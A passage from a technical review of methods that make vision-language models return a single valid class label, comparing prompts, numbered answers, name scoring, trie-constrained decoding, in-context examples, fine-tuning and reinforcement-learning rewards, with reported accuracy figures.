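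Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pressure to write a complete and coherent description matters more than length itself. A model begins with the objects it recognises most easily. When it runs out of them, it fills the rest of the description with things that would suit the scene instead of repeating itself. Most of these inventions recurred when the researchers used different prompts for the same picture, so they are not random.

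The researchers could also provoke such additions by replacing the stop marker at the end of a finished description with "There is also", which forced the model to name something else. They then compared the model's attention, meaning how strongly each part of the image influenced a word, for the new object and for the objects it had already mentioned. Invented objects tended to have scattered attention patterns similar to those of the earlier objects, whereas attention for real objects focused on the relevant part of the picture. For LLaVA-1.5, this similarity separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 82.3, compared with 70.7 for position alone (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

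Drift can help explain false details in an added description, but not why a model starts describing when the prompt asks for a class name. Two of InstructBLIP's captions in the 2023 study fit the pattern, since the doubtful details (the "walker hound" sign and the ladybug) come at or near the end. Drift might begin earlier with small, simple pictures, as it did with cropped ones, because they contain few objects to describe. This is an extrapolation, since Zheng and colleagues tested requests for full descriptions, not single-label instructions.

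A list of class names could grow in a similar way. After a model writes "horse" and a comma, the most coherent continuation is another name, whether or not the picture shows another object. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, and the LENS reply would be a poor example because the correct name comes last.

### Wrong names have a different cause

Zhang and colleagues studied why vision-language models give the wrong class name, rather than why the models add labels and descriptions. They counted a reply as correct if it included the right class name, so their explanation does not depend on whether the reply was a single label, a list or a sentence.

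To check whether LLaVA-1.5-7B loses the information needed for classification, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the vectors from its last layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. On ImageNet the classifier was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a similar classifier on CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA's own written answers, without a class list, contained the right name only 22.8% of the time. The model had most of the information but usually failed to turn it into the right words.

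LLaVA lacked training data that connected images with the class names. Its accuracy was 82.7% on ImageNet classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data, and 3.0% on those whose names occurred fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two orders agree perfectly. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes showed no such relationship with how often the names occurred in LLaVA's data. After Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on ImageNet, the relationship disappeared and accuracy rose to 85.7%.

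A further experiment shows how separate this is from the form of the answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained either on plain class names or on captions that included the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass".

| Test set | Before training | Trained on class names | Trained on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower) | 5.9% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| StanfordCars (196 car models) | 0.0% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
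| Caltech101 (101 kinds of object) | 47.1% | 97.5% | 95.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the type of data hardly matters as long as it contains the class names. That is true of recognition, which they measured, but the type of data could matter a great deal for the single-label task. The caption-trained model learned to put the right name inside a sentence, and most of those replies would probably score zero under strict matching.

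The two problems may still occur together in some replies. If the name "aquarium fish" was rare in a model's training data, the model may assign a higher probability to "a fish in a tank". This would fit InstructBLIP's high score on CIFAR-10, whose class names are everyday words, and its low score on CIFAR-100. A direct test would compare how often a model adds description for common and rare class names, but Zhang and colleagues checked only whether the right name appeared.

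## What makes a model return one valid label, and at what cost?

Software can force a vision-language model to return exactly one name from the class list, either by comparing the model's probabilities for all the listed names or by blocking every token that would lead outside the list. Both methods eliminate extra labels and added descriptions, but neither improves the model's ability to recognise images. Prompts, examples and further training only make a valid answer more likely, though examples and training can also improve recognition.

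### Stricter prompts

The easiest remedy is to state the rules in the prompt. Kisel and colleagues did so, but the models they tested still returned labels outside the class list, at rates that differed widely even among the three that received the same prompt. They did not repeat the test with a looser prompt, so it is unclear how many violations the rules prevented.

Rewording the question has little effect on recognition. Zhang and colleagues tried three wordings without a class list, such as "Identify the object in this image." On ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 19.7% and 22.8% and BLIP-2 between 24.3% and 27.6%. When they added "let's think step by step" to prompts that contained the class list, LLaVA's accuracy on Flowers102 rose from 10.2% to 18.1%, but BLIP-2's on Caltech101 fell from 22.3% to 16.1%. Such a prompt also encourages the extra text that a single-label instruction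 is meant to prevent, so software has to find the final answer in the reply.

### Numbers instead of names

A prompt can also number the classes and ask for a number, which leaves the model little room to answer with a description or an unlisted name. Kisel and colleagues compared the two formats on 625 pictures, scored here against the original labels.

| Model | Out-of-list answers, names | Out-of-list answers, numbers | Accuracy, names | Accuracy, numbers |
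|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 168 | 0 | 42.56% | 7.68% |
| Qwen3-VL | 61 | 0 | 64.16% | 48.00% |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 0 | 74.24% | 70.24% |
| InternVL3.5 | 6 | 6 | 63.68% | 57.60% |

Numbers eliminated out-of-list answers for three of the four models, but all four became less accurate. GPT-4o gave 23 fewer invalid answers and 25 fewer correct ones. LLaVA-OneVision's correct answers fell from 266 to 48.

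To answer with a number, a model has to recognise the object and then find its entry among 1,000, such as 0 for "tench". If it recognises the object but picks the wrong entry, it returns a valid number for something else. The study does not separate these errors from failures of recognition, but the pictures were the same in both formats, so picking the wrong entry probably explains most of the drop.

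Wrong numbers are also harder to notice and repair than unlisted names. Matching an unlisted name to the nearest listed one may repair it, but a wrong number looks like any other answer. Numbers make replies shorter and therefore cheaper, so Kisel and colleagues used them when GPT-4o had to list every class in a picture.

### Scoring every class name

Software can also ignore what the model would write and calculate how probable the model considers each class name. For a name c that consists of the tokens c_1 to c_L, there are two common scores:

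sum(c) = log p(c_1 | image, prompt) + … + log p(c_L | image, prompt, c_1, …, c_(L−1))

average(c) = sum(c) / L

The software returns the name with the highest score, so the result is always exactly one listed name. The prompt doesn't have to contain the list. InstructBLIP classified images this way.

Ranking the names is difficult because they differ in length. In the following invented example, the picture shows a guinea pig and the list has three names. Adding logarithms ranks the names in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, and averaging the logarithms ranks them by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

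| Class name | Probability of each token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| hamster | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| guinea pig | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| black-footed ferret | 0.05, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.35 |

"Hamster" scores highest when the log-probabilities of each label's tokens are summed, although "guinea" is the most probable first token. Each additional token multiplies the label's probability by a number below one, which puts longer names at a disadvantage. Averaging the log-probabilities instead puts "guinea pig" first, but it also moves the ferret ahead of the hamster. After "black", the rest of the ferret's name is almost certain whatever the picture shows, and these predictable tokens raise its average.

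Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on 1,000 pictures from each of four datasets. They also tried a correction called classifier-free guidance, which takes into account how probable a name is without the picture:

guided(c) = t × p(c | image, prompt) + (1 − t) × p(c | prompt)

If t is greater than 1, the second term is negative and lowers the score of names that are probable regardless of the picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

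| Model and method | ImageNet | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, free generation | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, sum | 34.8 | 14.5 | 26.7 | 77.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, average | 35.3 | 16.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, average with guidance | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| BLIP-2, free generation | 25.3 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 46.9 |
| BLIP-2, sum | 21.0 | 34.8 | 48.8 | 36.8 |
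| BLIP-2, average | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 12.3 |
| BLIP-2, average with guidance | 38.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

LLaVA improved on every dataset with either score. BLIP-2's accuracy on ImageNet fell with both, and averaging reduced it to 5.1%. Guidance then raised it to 38.7%, which suggests that names with predictable tokens had caused much of the drop. LLaVA's best ImageNet result was still 27 points below the 74.8% that its vision encoder, CLIP, reached with CLIP's own text encoder.

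The scoring methods had a class list and free generation did not, so their gains over it do not come only from the form of the answer. A fairer comparison puts the list in the same model's prompt. LLaVA then scored at most 70.5% on Caltech101, still below the 77.8% from the sum.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since the software has to evaluate every name separately. Zhang and colleagues estimate that classifying an ImageNet picture this way takes 1,000 times as long as free generation, and Kisel and colleagues cite the same estimate as a reason to prefer nearest-name mapping. The factor should be smaller if the software processes the picture and prompt once and reuses the result for all 1,000 names. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

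### Blocking tokens that lead outside the list

Constrained decoding gives the same guarantee in a single pass. Before the model generates each token, the software blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed name. It stores the names in a prefix tree, or trie, where names with the same beginning share a branch.

Suppose the list contains "steel arch bridge", "steel drum" and "suspension bridge", and each word is one token.

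1. At the start, the tree allows only "steel" and "suspension".
2. The software sets the log-probabilities of all other tokens to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes, which makes their probabilities zero. It then rescales the remaining ones so that they add up to one.
3. It picks one of the allowed tokens and moves along that branch. After "steel", the tree allows "arch" and "drum". After "suspension", it allows only "bridge".
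4. When the name is complete, it allows only the stop marker.

If A is the set of allowed tokens and Z is the sum of their original probabilities, the new probability of a token x is:

p_constrained(x) = p(x) / Z if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

The model cannot start a description, because the tree has no branch for "The" or "a". It also cannot add a second label, because the tree has no branch for a comma after a complete name.

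Real tokens complicate this because one token can cover part of a word or several letters shared by different names. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, build the tree from single characters and compute in advance which tokens are allowed at each point. Their method also handles names that begin with another complete name. After "sunglass", for example, it would allow both the stop marker and the ending that produces "sunglasses".

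A valid label can still be wrong. Suppose the model is about to answer "Brooklyn bridge", as Qwen3-VL did for one picture of a suspension bridge, and gives "Brooklyn" a probability of 0.70, "steel" 0.08 and "suspension" 0.06. Once the invalid tokens are blocked and the rest are rescaled, "steel" has 0.57 and "suspension" has 0.43, so software that always takes the most probable token picks "steel". The only labels that start with "steel" are "steel arch bridge" and "steel drum", so the answer will be wrong.

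Now suppose that "arch" has a probability of 0.10 after "steel", and that "bridge" has 0.90 after "steel arch" and 0.95 after "suspension". The model's original probability is then 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.007 for "steel arch bridge" and 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057 for "suspension bridge". Constrained decoding returns the first name although the second is about eight times as probable. Scoring whole names would have avoided this error, and beam search makes it less likely by keeping several partial names and comparing them as they grow. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem in random sampling, where blocking tokens step by step biases the choice among valid answers.

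Constrained decoding needs little extra computation if the software is suited to the task. Xu and Bouyarmane's program took 33 milliseconds to prepare the tree for 1,000 permitted strings. With 256 simultaneous requests, it handled 219 requests per second, compared with 104 for the same language model without constraints. The constrained replies averaged 3.2 tokens, compared with 8.7 for the unconstrained ones. XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose tool, handled 7.5 requests per second.

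Commercial services limit the length of such lists. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI permits 1,000 values, Google's Gemini fails at about 120, and Anthropic's time limit for preparing the constraint implies a maximum of a few hundred. The full ImageNet list would only just fit within OpenAI's limit.

Enforcing the structure of a model's output does not guarantee a valid label. Many services can guarantee a reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with a text field called "label". The text can still be "seagull" or "ox, barn" unless the developer also specifies the permitted values. Kisel and colleagues enforced the structure of GPT-4o's output through OpenAI's interface, but the model still gave answers outside the class list.

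### How blocking affects accuracy

If the software always takes the most probable token, blocking cannot change an answer that is already exactly one listed name, because every token of that answer is allowed. Blocking can change only invalid answers, which strict matching already counts as wrong.

This limits how much constrained decoding could have raised strict accuracy in the ImageNet test. Leaving aside pictures with no valid label, the most it could have added was 0.8 points for InternVL3.5, 4.6 for GPT-4o, 9.5 for Qwen3-VL and 24.9 for LLaVA-OneVision, and only if the model got every affected picture right. Nearest-name mapping achieved less than half of the possible gain for each model. The limits are less exact for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, which classified ten pictures per request, because changing one answer could affect the next.

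Xu and Bouyarmane measured how the constraint affects accuracy, but for text rather than images. They had language models sort questions and user requests into categories, with and without the constraint. The models either answered at once or reasoned first. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in per cent.

| Dataset | Immediate answer, free | Immediate answer, constrained | Reasoning first, free | Reasoning first, constrained |
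|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 36.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 63.1 |
| MASSIVE | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Banking77 | 48.8 | 56.8 | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| CLINC150 | 72.4 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 73.8 |

The gains were largest for models that often gave invalid answers. On Banking77, only 6.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's unconstrained answers were valid, and the constraint raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 24.8%. Gemma3 12B gave invalid answers less than 1% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed.

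Constraining Qwen3-8B to valid labels lowered its accuracy on CLINC150 by 9.4 points when it answered without reasoning first. The constraint forces the model to begin the label immediately, but does not change replies that are already just a valid label. The loss therefore probably comes from replies that the scoring program had accepted in another form, such as a correct label after a few introductory words. The loss disappeared when the model reasoned first.

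Xu and Bouyarmane report that constrained decoding gave the best accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. That count uses the better of the two constrained methods, so it includes Qwen3-8B on CLINC150 as a success. Reasoning first did not always help, and for gpt-oss-20b on TREC it lowered accuracy with constrained decoding from 72.9% to 60.4%.

There is less evidence for images. In *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, Toktassyn and Park (2026) used beam search with a prefix tree to classify CIFAR-100 images and photographs of textures with small vision-language models. They concluded that these models remained uncompetitive. On CIFAR-100, a small conventional network trained on the dataset reached 89.7%, and a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, reached 91.7%.

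### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can include labelled pictures before the one to classify, a method called in-context learning. Each example shows the model a class name and the form of the answer. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, Garosi, Farina and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with the class list in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

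| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.3 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.2 | 61.3 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 38.5 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 67.7 |
| Phi-4-MM | 39.6 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 53.0 |

With 16 examples, Qwen2-VL came close to the largest CLIP model, which scored 79.8% with the help of the same pool of labelled pictures.

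For each new picture, a small CLIP model picked the most similar examples from the pool, so the examples often included the correct label. A majority vote among the 16 retrieved labels scored 64.8%. Qwen2-VL scored much higher, so it was not just copying the most common label. LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-4-MM scored lower than the vote.

These results do not show whether examples reduce extra labels or descriptions, because Garosi and colleagues scored replies by text inclusion. Seeing 16 bare names could plausibly teach a model to answer with one, but the improvement may come entirely from better recognition.

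*Beyond Task Performance* (Shukor, Rame and colleagues, 2023) suggests that examples in the prompt may not reliably control the form of a model's answer. The study tested ten models with 3 to 80 billion parameters, using randomly chosen examples. The examples only slightly improved how well the models followed instructions in conversations and descriptions. In image captions, four examples reduced the number of invented objects, but adding more examples increased it again, especially for the smaller models. The models were early ones, and the study did not include single-label classification.

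Examples also lengthen each request and require labelled data. LLaVA-1.5 represents each picture as 576 vectors, so 16 examples would add 9,216 vectors to every request. Garosi and colleagues drew their examples from a pool with up to 16 pictures per class, which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would mean up to 16,000 labelled pictures.

### Training for a single label

Training experiments by Shiono and colleagues suggest that a modest number of examples with stated output formats can make bare answers more common. A more direct approach is to train the model on images paired with only the class name. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) argues that this builds the restriction to known classes into the model and is more reliable than a restrictive prompt.

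Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images together with the model's original 665,000 instruction examples. Its ImageNet accuracy rose to 84.4%, almost as high as after training on ImageNet alone, and including the instruction examples prevented the loss of general ability described earlier. One pass through the combined data took 3.5 days on four GPUs, compared with 1.4 days for ImageNet alone.

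Changing only the adapter was enough. Also changing the language model with LoRA gave about the same accuracy on three smaller datasets, and this training repeatedly became unstable on ImageNet. The accuracy figures again come from text inclusion, so they do not measure how many replies contained only the class name.

A model trained to answer from one list of labels may learn only that list. The LLaVA copy that Zhai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 kept answering with CIFAR-10 labels when the prompt listed other classes. A classifier whose categories change often would need to be retrained after each change, or trained on many different lists.

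Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to imitate a reference text. The model generates several replies to the same picture, and a rule assigns each a reward. *Visual-RFT* (2025) uses two rewards for image classification:

R = R_accuracy + R_format

R_accuracy is 1 if the model's class matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. R_format rewards the model for placing its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) describes the accuracy rule as an exact match, which would penalise extra labels and descriptions as well as wrong names.

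Suppose a model gives eight answers for the aquarium fish, all with the markers in place. Two are "aquarium fish" and receive an accuracy reward of 1. The other six include "flatfish", "a fish in a tank" and "aquarium fish, flatfish", and all receive 0. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, compares each reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − average) / standard deviation

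The average reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two exact answers each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes the exact answers more probable and the others less probable. If all eight answers had received the same reward, the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that picture.

The reward is the same for a wrong name as for a correct name with something added, so the model gets no credit for recognising the fish. When a picture has several correct labels, a rule that accepts only the original one would also give a true answer such as "barn" the same reward as a false one.

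*Visual-RFT* reports that reasoning before the answer improves classification, but the reasoning makes replies longer and slower, and software has to remove it to get the label. Neither kind of training guarantees a valid answer, so a program that cannot handle invalid answers still needs constrained decoding or a check afterwards.

### When the picture does not have one right label

A method that always returns a listed name must return a wrong one when none fits. Constrained decoding, for example, would have replaced each of GPT-4o's abstentions in the ImageNet test with a class name.

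A simple solution is to add "none of these" to the class list, where it becomes one more name to score or one more branch of the prefix tree. Getting the model to use it at the right times is harder. Shukor and colleagues tested their models on a dataset in which about 22% of the questions had nothing to do with the picture, and the models were supposed to answer those with a set keyword. The models rarely did so without examples. Examples helped considerably, but even the best model was poor at telling which questions to decline.

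How often a model should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct label is worth 1, "none of these" is worth 0 and a false label costs c. If the probability that the best label is correct is p, giving that label is worthwhile when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a false label is three times the reward for a correct one, the model should answer only when p is above 0.75. This rule requires reliable probabilities, and constrained decoding can make them misleading. In the bridge example, the two allowed words had a combined probability of only 0.14 before rescaling and 1 afterwards. Software could record the total before rescaling and send images with a low total to a person. A low total does not prove that no class fits, though. In the bridge example, it was low because the model was about to give a more specific name, and it would also be low for a model that usually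 begins its answers with "The".

Pictures with several correct labels are much more common than pictures with none. For these, the prompt can ask for every listed class in the picture, and the prefix tree can allow a comma after each complete name and then restart, so that every item in the reply is a valid class name. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o this kind of request for the difficult pictures on which annotators had replaced the original label. Its accuracy was about 34% against the annotators' first set of labels and 55% after they rechecked the disputed pictures.

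Training can reward such answers too. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a reward based on the overlap between the predicted labels P and the correct labels G:

reward = number of labels in both P and G / number of labels in either

For the photograph of an ox, a barn and a fence, the answer "ox" receives a reward of 1/3 if all three labels are in G, and "ox, barn, fence" receives 1. Adding "tractor" to the three labels reduces the reward to 3/4. If G contains only "ox", the three-label answer receives 1/3 and "ox" receives 1. The same rule can therefore train a model to give one label or several, depending on how people labelled the pictures.
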